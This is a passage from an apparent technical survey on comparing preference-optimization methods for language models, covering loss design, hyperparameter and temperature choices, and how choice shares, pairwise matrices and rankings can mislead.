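$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}}=-\log\sigma(\beta r_w-\beta r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{point}}=-\log\sigma(\beta r_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$$

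Suppose beta is 1 and the chosen and rejected responses score 3 and 1. The pairwise loss is then 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 1.36. If training lowers both scores by 2, the pairwise loss stays the same because the gap hasn't changed, but the pointwise loss falls to 0.63. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of a model's capacity on shifts like this, which don't improve the ranking. They expect this to matter mostly on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and too little for either kind of loss to do well on very hard ones.

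All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on Llama 3.1 8B and on Mistral 7B, on every chat measure. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so if the labels meant nothing, this exact split would come up with a probability of 1/70, or about 1.4%. Results for the 3B model were mixed. The researchers also tested three kinds of score in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. These are the average accuracies on the six mathematics tests:

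| Score used in the loss | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds ratio (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO's reward | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version scores higher every time, by less than a point at 7B and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14B. These tests have answer keys, so a judge's preferences can't explain the result.

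The search had flaws, but they don't seem to explain the pairwise methods' lead. Gorbatovski and colleagues apparently chose at least some of the chat settings on AlpacaEval 2, one of the benchmarks they report. They also gave the methods unequal numbers of tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, they tested 36 combinations of beta and learning rate for NCA, 18 for DPO, and only 7 for SimPO, because they tried a single learning rate for it. Each pointwise method had 24 to 36 tries, and each pairwise method had 7 to 24. Selecting the luckiest run would have favored the pointwise methods, but they still lost. The pairwise methods also stayed ahead when the researchers averaged each method's three best configurations rather than taking only the best.

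### Twenty variants with shared settings

Li compared more methods but didn't tune them individually. Li trained all the models, which were from the Qwen 2.5 Instruct family, on preference pairs built from GSM8K's training problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li ran DPO and 19 other methods with five seeds each. None of the 19 was significantly better than DPO after Bonferroni correction, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

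With only five seeds per method, this test has little power. A variant whose accuracy varied between seeds as much as DPO's (a standard deviation of 2.27 points) would have had to beat DPO by about 6 points for the difference to be significant. Li puts the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, but these results don't rule out that some variants are several points better than DPO.

In a smaller comparison of five methods, SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. The table also gives a second score for the 7B models. Strict scoring requires the answer in the prescribed format, while flexible scoring looks for it anywhere in the response.

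| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO's first place depends on the strict format, since under flexible scoring it drops to fourth and DPO is first. Li acknowledges that formatting drives the reversal. The 7B results also amount to one run per method, because the bug that made all seeds identical still affected them. Li trained the 1.5B models in full but the 7B models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights. A check at 3B found little difference between the two kinds of training, but Li did not run full training at 7B.

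Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained a 7B Qwen 2.5 model for mathematics and tuned both methods. On GSM8K, DPO scored 83.0% and SimPO 78.9%. This result doesn't support the idea that SimPO overtakes DPO at this size, though it isn't a replication because their model and training data were different.

GSM8K is also a narrow test of methods that developers mainly use to improve chat, where preferences reflect judgments about tone, detail and helpfulness. Even within mathematics, the differences on GSM8K didn't appear on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, where the scores of five 1.5B models trained on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of one another. The standard error of a single MATH score is about 0.6 points, so the models' order means very little.

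### The same beta in different losses

SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters may be due to the settings Li used rather than the method itself. Li writes that the 20-variant comparison used each method's published defaults, but the appendix lists a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5 for SimPO, and Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5. The appendix doesn't explicitly say that these values were used in the 20-variant comparison. However, SimPO scored 38.2% in that comparison and 38.7% in the five-method one, which suggests that Li used the same settings in both.

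A beta of 0.1 is normal for DPO but very low for SimPO, because DPO multiplies beta by a log-probability ratio summed over all the tokens in a response, while SimPO multiplies it by an average per token. For a response of 200 tokens, SimPO would need a beta of 20 to give each token the weight that DPO gives it with a beta of 0.1. The best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found differ by factors of roughly this size:

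| Task and model | Best beta for DPO | Best beta for SimPO | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Chat, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 1.0 | 333 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 20 | 200 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.05 | 20 | 400 |

The ratio is smallest for summaries, which are also the shortest responses. In the settings that Li lists, the ratio is 1.

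The low beta also changes the effect of SimPO's gamma. Gamma is the target margin between the chosen and rejected responses after their average log-probabilities per token are multiplied by beta, so the chosen response's average must exceed the rejected one's by gamma divided by beta. With a beta of 2.0 and a gamma of 1.0, both within the recommended ranges, the required gap is 0.5. With Li's values, it is 5, which few pairs will ever reach because the tokens of the chosen response must on average be about 148 times as probable as those of the rejected one.

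Normally, SimPO gives less weight to a pair as the model learns to rank it correctly. For a gap of Δ, the weight is σ(γ − βΔ):

| Gap Δ | Beta 2.0, gamma 1.0 | Beta 0.1, gamma 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

With the low beta, the loss gives nearly the same weight to pairs the model has already learned as to pairs it still gets wrong, so training keeps adjusting the model on all of them. This could well have damaged the 1.5B model, although only a rerun with other settings could confirm it. It doesn't explain why SimPO did so well under strict scoring at 7B, apparently with the same beta. But Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO settings reverses between small and large Qwen3 models. If the same is true of SimPO, a fixed setting could suit one size and not another, and the change in rank would be weak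 evidence about the methods themselves.

### Identical settings and equal effort

Li gives two reasons for not tuning each variant: many practitioners use published defaults, and separate searches for 20 methods would take a lot of compute. Testing defaults is useful because a method that works well without tuning has an advantage, but the test has to use the published defaults. To show that one loss is better than another, researchers also need to search for good settings for each, which will usually differ.

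Equal tuning effort is harder to define than identical settings. Giving every method the same number of runs is a reasonable start, but a method with three settings to tune needs more runs than a method with two to be searched as thoroughly. The range of values tried also matters. In the mathematics experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO's best beta was 20, the highest value they tried, so an even higher one might have worked better. Mahadik and colleagues advise extending the range whenever the best value lies at its edge.

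Researchers trying to get good results from a rival method can also end up redesigning it. In one experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO in its original one-stage form had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. When they moved the supervised fine-tuning into a separate stage, ORPO reached 24.1%. The two-stage result is the better test of ORPO's preference loss, but the one-stage result is closer to what a user would get by following the original method.

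A fair search needn't be very expensive. Mahadik and colleagues needed 169 GPU-hours to train an 8B model with nine DPO settings on UltraFeedback, and another 86 to evaluate the results, including intermediate checkpoints. At the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumes, this comes to about $765. Stopping the weaker settings after 30% of training would lower the cost further, but it could discard the setting that would have performed best.

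## Temperature and other generation settings

A language model only produces probabilities for the next token, so researchers must also choose generation settings, which determine how these probabilities become text. Changing the settings requires no further training, but it can change the size of a method's lead and sometimes which method wins.

### How the settings work

The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z_i*, called a logit. The temperature *T* controls how the logits become probabilities:

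$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For instance, after "The film was", a model might give "good" a logit of 2, "fine" a logit of 1 and "purple" a logit of 0:

| Temperature | good | fine | purple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The formula doesn't work at temperature 0, where the model takes the most likely token every time, a method called greedy decoding. In a hundred choices like this one, the model would write the odd word about nine times at temperature 1 and once or twice at 0.5. Each odd word also becomes part of the text the model has to continue.

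Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales their probabilities to total 1. With *p* at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "good" and "fine" add up to 91%, so "purple" is removed. At temperature 2 they add up to only 81%, so "purple" stays in. A paper that reports the temperature but not top-p therefore leaves out a setting that affects which tokens can be sampled.

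A repetition penalty above 1 lowers the probability of tokens that already occur in the prompt or response, and a value below 1 raises it. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the penalty for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A penalty of 1.2 slightly raised the AlpacaEval score, while 0.9 worked best on GSM8K, probably because calculations have to repeat numbers.

The maximum length setting cuts off responses that exceed a fixed number of tokens, so it matters most for methods that produce long responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) limited every summary to 128 tokens in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Even when the limit is the same for all methods, a judge may see unfinished summaries from only one of them.

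### Why preference training changes the effect of temperature

Sampling probabilities depend only on the ratio of each logit to the temperature, so doubling every logit has the same effect as halving the temperature. If training doubles a model's logits, the model at temperature 1 is only as random as it was at 0.5 before training.

Preference optimization tends to push models in this direction. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the best possible solution to the DPO objective when there are two responses and a share *p* of people prefer response *y*:

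$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

If 80% of people prefer one of two responses and the starting model assigns both the same probability, the odds in the data are 4 to 1. With beta at 0.1, the objective raises those odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. The trained model would give the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this solution.

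Raising the temperature is a poor way to restore the 80/20 split. That would take a temperature of 10 applied to whole responses, but ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time. At a token-level temperature of 1.4, the DPO model that Slocum and colleagues trained was already producing many non-words.

The preference data can add to the effect. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favor responses that are already likely under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

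Measurements mostly agree with the theory. Song and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the models that Meng and colleagues had released, and found that preference optimization reduced the variation between samples on several benchmarks, including AlpacaEval. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) likewise found that the decoding method matters less for aligned models than for unaligned ones. But the effect differs between alignment methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) found that on one measure of diversity, PPO, DPO and KTO gave less varied responses than the SFT model, while ORPO did not. Models trained with different methods may therefore not be equally random at the same temperature.

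### The DPO paper's temperature sweep

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts at temperatures from 0 to 1. Both methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. At temperature 0, the best setting for PPO, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO was much more sensitive to temperature, and at high temperatures it could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, which had no training on summaries, so DPO's lead was much larger near temperature 1.

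GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries at temperature 1 to its summaries at temperature 0 only 12% of the time, and human raters did so 17% of the time. DPO at 0.25 beat PPO at 0 in 54% of GPT-4's comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these two GPT-4 results imply that DPO at 0.25 would beat PPO at 1 about 90% of the time. A comparison of the same two trained models could therefore show DPO winning narrowly or by a wide margin, depending on PPO's temperature.

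Rafailov and colleagues also tested both models on news articles, using the two temperatures that had worked best on Reddit posts. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries at temperature 0 and 31% at 0.25, while PPO won 26% and 23%. DPO's lead in points depends on which results are compared:

| | PPO at 0 | PPO at 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO at 0 | 10 | 13 |
| DPO at 0.25 | 5 | 8 |

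DPO is ahead in all four cases, so here the temperature affects only the size of its lead.

### Later sweeps

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) repeated this test on Reddit summaries with several variants of DPO. Lower temperatures again gave better results, and the paper's own method performed best at every temperature.

Xu, Ye and colleagues used temperature 1 for their main results on Reddit summaries and dialogue, and also tested 0.75 and 0.25. On summaries, DPO improved as the temperature fell, as it had in 2023, but PPO got worse. PPO therefore got its best result at the default temperature of 1, where DPO got its worst. Their own method, DRPO, beat both at all three temperatures. On dialogue, the methods ranked in the same order at every temperature.

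A sweep can also show that a lead exists only at some temperatures. In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment*, Xue, Wang and Ji (2023) compared DPO with their own method, MEET, using a reward model as the judge. At temperature 0, the stronger version of MEET won 48.0% of dialogue comparisons and lost 40.8%. At higher temperatures, DPO caught up on dialogue but fell further behind on summaries. Xue and colleagues attribute both results to length: DPO's responses were longer, especially at high temperatures, and the dialogue data favors long responses while the summary data favors short ones. At temperature 1, some of DPO's summaries also contained invented details.

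Janiak and colleagues measured several qualities separately at temperatures of 0.1 and 1, with models based on LLaMA-7B and Llama 3.1 70B as the main judge. Raising the temperature made responses more diverse but less concise, and didn't reduce factual accuracy overall. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, KTO was the most accurate method at the low temperature, whereas DPO did better at the high one. The refusal rates also show a reversal:

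| Error | Method | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing harmless AlpacaEval prompts | DPO | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| | PPO | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Answering harmful DataAdvisor prompts | DPO | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| | PPO | 0.4% | 2.0% |

PPO makes fewer unnecessary refusals than DPO at temperature 0.1 but more than twice as many at temperature 1. On harmful prompts, PPO still does slightly better than DPO at temperature 1. On BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts, PPO's error rate hardly changed between the two temperatures (18.0% and 17.9%), so PPO isn't always more sensitive to temperature than DPO.

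### Why the findings on PPO disagree

Rafailov and colleagues found that PPO's summaries got better as the temperature fell, while Xu, Ye and colleagues found the opposite. The second group suggests that their PPO model does best near temperature 1 because it trained on its own samples at that temperature. This is plausible, since the reward model only scored the kind of text that the PPO model wrote during training. But PPO always learns from its own samples, usually at a temperature of about 1, so this alone is unlikely to explain why Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 model did best at 0.

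Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of opponent. In 2023, the opponent was a fixed set of human-written summaries. In 2025, the methods played each other, all at the same temperature, so lowering it changed both sides. PPO's win rate could then fall even if its summaries improved, as long as its opponents' improved more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the results could look like this:

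| Match | Temperature 1 | Lower temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO against fixed summaries | 55% | 62% |
| DPO against fixed summaries | 50% | 69% |
| PPO against DPO | 55% | 42% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that both findings could be true of the same models. Testing the 2025 models against fixed summaries would settle whether PPO's output really got worse.

The PPO models also differed. The 2023 model had six billion parameters. The 2025 model had one billion, and Xu, Ye and colleagues had to train it at full numerical precision because it could otherwise collapse. The temperature used during training matters too. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) trained PPO on puzzle games at five fixed temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. In Sokoban, higher temperatures tended to improve success on the first attempt. In FrozenLake, every temperature above 1 reduced the share of puzzles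 that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. These results come from games rather than summaries, but they suggest that models labeled "PPO" may respond quite differently to temperature.

### The settings behind SimPO's scores

Meng and colleagues took their AlpacaEval 2 temperatures for Mistral-Base (0.7) and Mistral-Instruct (0.5) from earlier models, Zephyr and a Snorkel model, both trained with DPO. For Llama 3, they tried five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 with the DPO version of Llama-3-Base and used the best, 0.9, for every method. If these choices favored any method, it was probably DPO, which makes SimPO's lead somewhat more convincing. But 0.9 was the highest temperature they tried, so DPO might have done better at a higher one.

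*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* uses sampling on AlpacaEval and greedy decoding on Arena-Hard, so the two benchmarks differ in generation settings as well as in prompts. In the Mistral-Instruct set-up, SimPO beats CPO by 6.0 points on AlpacaEval's raw win rate but trails it by 1.6 on Arena-Hard. The published scores can't show whether the prompts or the temperature caused the reversal.

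Song and colleagues show that the difference in settings can matter. They scored seven models with greedy decoding and with 16 samples per prompt at temperature 1. These are the results for four of them, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, greedy | AlpacaEval 2, sampled | Arena-Hard, greedy | Arena-Hard, sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.8 | 29.2 | 23.5 | 18.4 |
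| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 19.1 | 23.7 | 16.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 23.1 | 24.1 | 32.8 | 27.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 15.4 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 12.6 |

Compared with greedy decoding, sampling raised the AlpacaEval scores of six of the seven models and lowered the Arena-Hard scores of six. Mistral was the exception both times. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 is practically tied with Llama 3 under greedy decoding, at 0.2 points ahead, but falls 2.3 points behind with sampling. Song and colleagues suggest that sampling lowers Arena-Hard scores because the benchmark's prompts are harder and more than half involve code. On HumanEval's programming problems, sampling cut Llama 3's score from 58.5% to 31.8%.

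### Which temperature to report

Using one temperature for all methods takes little compute and prevents researchers from picking a flattering value for each method. But they still choose the shared value, which may suit one method better than another. Using a shared temperature also hides that some methods have sharper output distributions than others.

Researchers can instead give each method its best temperature, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue. This treats temperature as a setting to tune, like beta or the learning rate, and shows what each method can achieve, but it hides how sensitive a method is to temperature. The figures of 61% and 57% don't show that PPO performs far worse at high temperatures, which matters to a developer who needs varied output.

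Choosing the temperature with the best score also favors lucky runs, because scores vary between samples even when nothing else changes. Over the 16 runs by Song and colleagues, the AlpacaEval scores of six models had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.0 points. Qwen2-7B's was 2.5, and its best and worst runs were 8.6 points apart. If five temperatures are equally good and a researcher reports the best of five single runs, the score will be about 1 point too high on average for a typical model and 2.9 points too high for Qwen2-7B. Methods that sharpen the output less may therefore gain more from this selection. Choosing the temperature on separate prompts removes the bias.

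A full curve shows a method's best score and how much its score varies with temperature. If one method leads at every temperature, as in some of the sweeps above, the researchers' choice of temperature doesn't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how developers will use the model. Each point often comes from a single set of responses, so a dip of 2 points may mean nothing without error bars. Sweeps also usually hold top-p and the maximum length fixed, so they don't show the effects of those settings. Testing five temperatures on AlpacaEval takes 4,025 comparisons per model, instead of 805 for one temperature.

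For a paper that claims one method is better than another, the best choice is probably to pick each method's temperature on prompts separate from the test set, report the main result at those temperatures, and add a curve of performance across temperatures. The curve can use fewer prompts to save money, since it is mainly meant to show large drops like PPO's.

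## Comparing three or more methods at once

Researchers who test a new method against several others have to combine many comparisons into one result. They do this in three ways, which produce percentages that look alike in a table but mean different things.

| Format | How it works | What a score of 40% means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice shares | Raters see one response from each method and pick the best | With four methods, a good result, because chance is 25% |
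| Pairwise matrix | The judge compares every pair of methods | The method lost to that particular rival |
| Shared opponent | Each method meets the same fixed opponent, and researchers rank the win rates | The method is weaker than the opponent but may still be the best one tested |

### Choice shares in SLiC-HF

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used choice shares to test a method that trains a model to give preferred summaries a higher probability than rejected ones. Raters saw four summaries of the same Reddit post: a human-written reference and one each from an SFT model, the SLiC-HF model, and a further fine-tuned version of the SFT model. That last model was trained on the best of eight summaries the SFT model had written for each post, as picked by a ranking model trained on human preferences.

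The test covered 100 posts. Three raters judged each one and chose the best summary by majority vote. The raters also graded every summary from 1 to 5. The last column comes from a separate test in which the ranking model compared summaries with the references.

| Summary | Chosen as best | Average grade | Win rate against the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 13% | 3.17 | 50% |
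| SFT | 5% | 3.10 | 45% |
| Further fine-tuning | 5% | 3.32 | 65% |
| SLiC-HF | 73% | 3.82 | 86% |

The remaining 4% had no winner. Zhao and colleagues report no significance test for the shares, but SLiC-HF's lead is far too large to be due to chance. With 100 posts, the 95% interval for its share runs from about 64% to 81%.

The 73% isn't a win rate, though. In a separate two-way test, raters preferred SLiC-HF to an earlier PPO model 66% of the time, which Zhao and colleagues mark as statistically significant. The 66% isn't necessarily a weaker result than the 73%, because the two-way test had a different chance level (50%) and compared SLiC-HF with a different model.

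Choice shares do set limits on the win rates. If raters would also prefer their favorite of the four in a two-way match, SLiC-HF beats the reference on at least 73% of posts, and on at most 87% because the reference was the favorite on 13%. For methods with small shares, these limits are too wide to be very informative. The reference could beat the further fine-tuned model on anywhere from 13% to 95% of posts.

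The order of those two is doubtful. Raters chose the reference more often, 13% to 5%, but gave the further fine-tuned model higher grades on average. The ranking model also ranked the fine-tuned model higher, but its ranking isn't neutral because it was used to pick that model's training data. Chance could explain the gap in shares, since a 13 to 5 split has a p-value of about 0.10. But choice shares can also produce such a reversal systematically, because they count only first choices. Suppose one method always comes second, and each of three rivals comes first on a third of the prompts. That method beats each rival on two thirds of the prompts, yet its choice share is zero.

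### Three-way tests of rejection sampling and LiPO

Two later papers from overlapping teams at Google used the same format with three methods. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2023) compared three sources of preference pairs. Standard DPO trains on the original human-labelled pairs, whose responses often come from other models. The second method samples new pairs from the SFT model and labels them with a reward model. The paper's own method, RSO, also samples from the SFT model but accepts each response with a probability that depends on its reward, so that the accepted responses resemble what an ideally trained model would write.

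They tested the three sources on Reddit summaries and dialogue, using both DPO's loss and a hinge loss, which stops rewarding a wider gap once it reaches a set margin.

| Task and loss | Original pairs | SFT samples | RSO | No winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, DPO loss | 21% | 10% | 48% | 21% |
| Summaries, hinge loss | 21% | 11% | 46% | 22% |
| Dialogue, DPO loss | 15% | 22% | 31% | 32% |
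| Dialogue, hinge loss | 13% | 22% | 33% | 32% |

Three raters judged each item, and the majority vote again decided. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that 47 raters completed a median of 16 tasks each, but they give neither the number of items nor a significance test. If the mean was close to the median, the raters made about 750 judgments, enough for about 60 items in each row. The real numbers could well be higher, because a few crowd workers often complete a large share of the tasks.

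Readers can use the number of items *n* to check whether a gap between two choice shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is larger than chance would explain:

$$\mathrm{SE}(p_1-p_2)=\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}$$

With 60 items, RSO's lead over the original pairs on summaries (48% to 21%, with the DPO loss) is 2.7 standard errors. Its lead over SFT samples on dialogue (31% to 22%) is only 1.0 standard errors. Even with 240 items, the same dialogue lead would be 1.9 standard errors.

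Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out that raters chose RSO more than twice as often as DPO on both tasks. On dialogue, the shares were 31% and 15%, and the other 54% of items don't show which of the two was better. RSO was probably better overall, since its average grade was higher (3.37 to 3.04), but the shares alone don't establish that.

Chance levels also depend on how researchers count the votes. If three raters pick at random from three responses, they all disagree on 22% of items. When a win takes at least two votes, each method is therefore expected to win 26% of items, not 33%. With four responses, it is expected to win 16%, not 25%.

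In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared LiPO-λ, a method that learns from ranked lists of responses, with two versions of DPO. One version splits each list into pairs, and the other uses a loss for the whole list. On summaries, raters chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, pairwise DPO 19% and listwise DPO 16%. On dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. Liu, Qin and colleagues conclude that LiPO-λ is better on both tasks, again without a significance test. The dialogue result has a more basic problem, because votes for DPO were split between its two versions.

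### Vote splitting

Suppose methods A and A′ produce identical responses, and each beats method B on 55% of prompts. In a three-way test where raters choose the best response, they choose B on 45% of prompts. On the other 55%, they pick A or A′ at random, so each gets 27.5%. B appears to win easily, even though it loses to each of the others in a direct comparison.

Converting shares into win rates requires assuming that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on which other options are available. This assumption, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, fails here because the odds are 55 to 45 without A′ and 27.5 to 45 with it.

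The same problem makes LiPO-λ's dialogue result hard to interpret. If independence holds, raters would prefer LiPO-λ to pairwise DPO in 27 / (27 + 20), or 57%, of decided cases. If the two versions of DPO wrote interchangeable responses, they split the 40% of votes that either would have received alone, and LiPO-λ would win only 27 / (27 + 40), or 40%, of decided cases. The true rate is probably between the two. Raters gave LiPO-λ a slightly higher average grade (3.72 versus 3.66), and an AI judge also favored it, so it may well be the better method. On summaries, LiPO-λ would win 53% of decided cases even if the two versions of DPO were interchangeable.

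### When a statistical model can correct for it

The Bradley-Terry model has an extension to choices among several options, called the Plackett-Luce model. If method *i* has strength *s_i*, the probability that raters choose it from a set *S* is

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a full ranking, the model multiplies the probability of choosing the best of all the responses by the probability of choosing the best of those that remain, and so on.

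The formula also shows how much choice shares and win rates can differ. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to the SFT model's summaries 71% of the time, and preferred those from a model trained on human feedback to the SFT model's 73% of the time. In a three-way choice, the same strengths would give shares of about 40% for the AI-feedback model, 44% for the human-feedback model and 16% for the SFT model.

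The Plackett-Luce model can't correct for vote splitting because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the model, the odds between two options are always e^(*s_i* − *s_j*), whatever else is in the set.

| | A | A′ | B | Implied win rate of A over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares predicted from the 55% win rates | 35.5% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 55% |
| Actual shares with identical responses | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45.0% | 38% |

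The prediction would be right if A and A′ were equally strong but did well on different prompts. Methods in the same paper often share an SFT model and preference data, so they are likely to do well on many of the same prompts. The more their results overlap, the more a Plackett-Luce fit to choice shares will underestimate their strength.

Collecting pairwise results solves the problem in this example. A and A′ each beat B 55 to 45 and tie with each other, so Bradley-Terry gives both a strength 0.2 above B's. Having raters rank all the responses would also work, because a full ranking contains every pairwise result. The three Google papers may not need new data. Their raters graded every response from 1 to 5, so the researchers could count how often one method's grade was higher than another's on the same prompt and treat equal grades as ties.

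### Reading a full pairwise matrix

A pairwise matrix has a row and a column for each method, and each entry is the row method's win rate against the column method. An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* has three of these matrices, one each for models based on Llama, Mistral and Zephyr. The paper's three methods use the gap between two responses' ratings differently. RDPO adds the gap to DPO's loss, RIPO does the same with a squared error, and ML-RDPO combines DPO's loss with a separate term that fits the gap.

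The matrices mostly agree with the paper's results against GPT-4. RDPO did consistently well against GPT-4, and the matrices show high win rates for it against every other method on all three base models. ML-RDPO generally did better than RDPO in the Mistral and Zephyr matrices but slightly worse in the Llama matrix. The Llama matrix also shows that IPO is a strong rival, which is harder to see from the comparison with GPT-4.

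A matrix can also show how particular pairs of methods compare. ML-RDPO's loss is essentially DPO's loss plus that of another method, Distilled DPO, so readers will probably want to know whether ML-RDPO beats both. Further matrices for three small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, show that it does at every size, although other methods beat it on these models.

Opposite entries in a win-rate matrix should add up to 100% if ties count as half. They don't in these matrices because the researchers ran the judge twice, independently, for each pair. For example, if A's entry against B is 58% and B's against A is 46%, the sum is 104%. The best estimate of A's win rate is then the average of 58% and 54% (100% − 46%), which is 56%.

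The deviations from 100% show how consistent the judge is. Random changes between runs should put some sums above 100% and others below. If nearly all the sums are above 100%, the judge may favor the response it sees first, and the row method's response may always have come first. If nearly all are below, the researchers may have counted ties as losses. The sums don't measure the error from the choice of prompts, since both runs use the same prompts.

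### How new entrants change a ranking

Researchers often turn a matrix of pairwise win rates into a ranking by averaging each row. Each win rate depends only on the two methods being compared, but the averages also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose there are no ties, A beats B on 54% of prompts and C on 62%, and B beats C on 69%. A ranks first, with an average of 58% to B's 57.5%. If the researchers then add C′, a variant of C with the same results against A and B, B moves into first place, with an average of 61.3% to A's 59.3%.

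| Methods in the comparison | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 54.0% | 46.0% | A |
| A, B and C | 58.0% | 57.5% | A |
| A, B, C and C′ | 59.3% | 61.3% | B |

B takes the lead because it is especially good at beating C, which now counts twice. Bradley-Terry doesn't prevent this, because when every pair plays the same number of matches, it ranks the methods in the same order as their average win rates. New entrants wouldn't change the order if the results fitted the model exactly, but these results don't fit it exactly. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) warns that even impartially designed leaderboards can be manipulated as long as they use Bradley-Terry.

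In voting theory, a system has independence of clones if adding a near-copy of one candidate doesn't change how the others rank. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Elo ratings lack this property, and argues that a good rating system should also be unaffected by redundant prompts. This matters for papers on preference optimization because their tables often include several variants of DPO. Including one more variant could change which method ranks first, even if the authors don't intend to mislead.

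Averaging ranks across benchmarks causes a similar problem. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows that adding or removing one model can reverse the average-rank order of two others. Suppose A ranks first and B second on three benchmarks, and B ranks first and A second on two. If a new model ranks between them on those two and last on the other three, A's average rank worsens from 1.4 to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, which puts B ahead.

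One advantage of rank-based scores is that they are harder to manipulate by training on the test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks when models were ranked by the average share of rivals they beat, but only 13 when they were ranked by average score. But for a paper with a handful of rivals chosen by its authors, the bigger concern is probably that rank-based scores depend on which methods are included. Average scores and win rates against a shared opponent avoid this problem, because adding a method leaves the other scores unchanged.

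### Ranking with ties

Even when the scores are sound, ranking methods can make tiny differences look like a meaningful order. Liu, Qin and colleagues used an AI judge to compare seven losses against the same set of target texts, and they report a 95% interval for each win rate. On summaries, the methods in second, third and fourth place are within 0.07 points of each other, but each interval extends more than 1 point on either side of the win rate. On dialogue, the same three methods rank in the opposite order.

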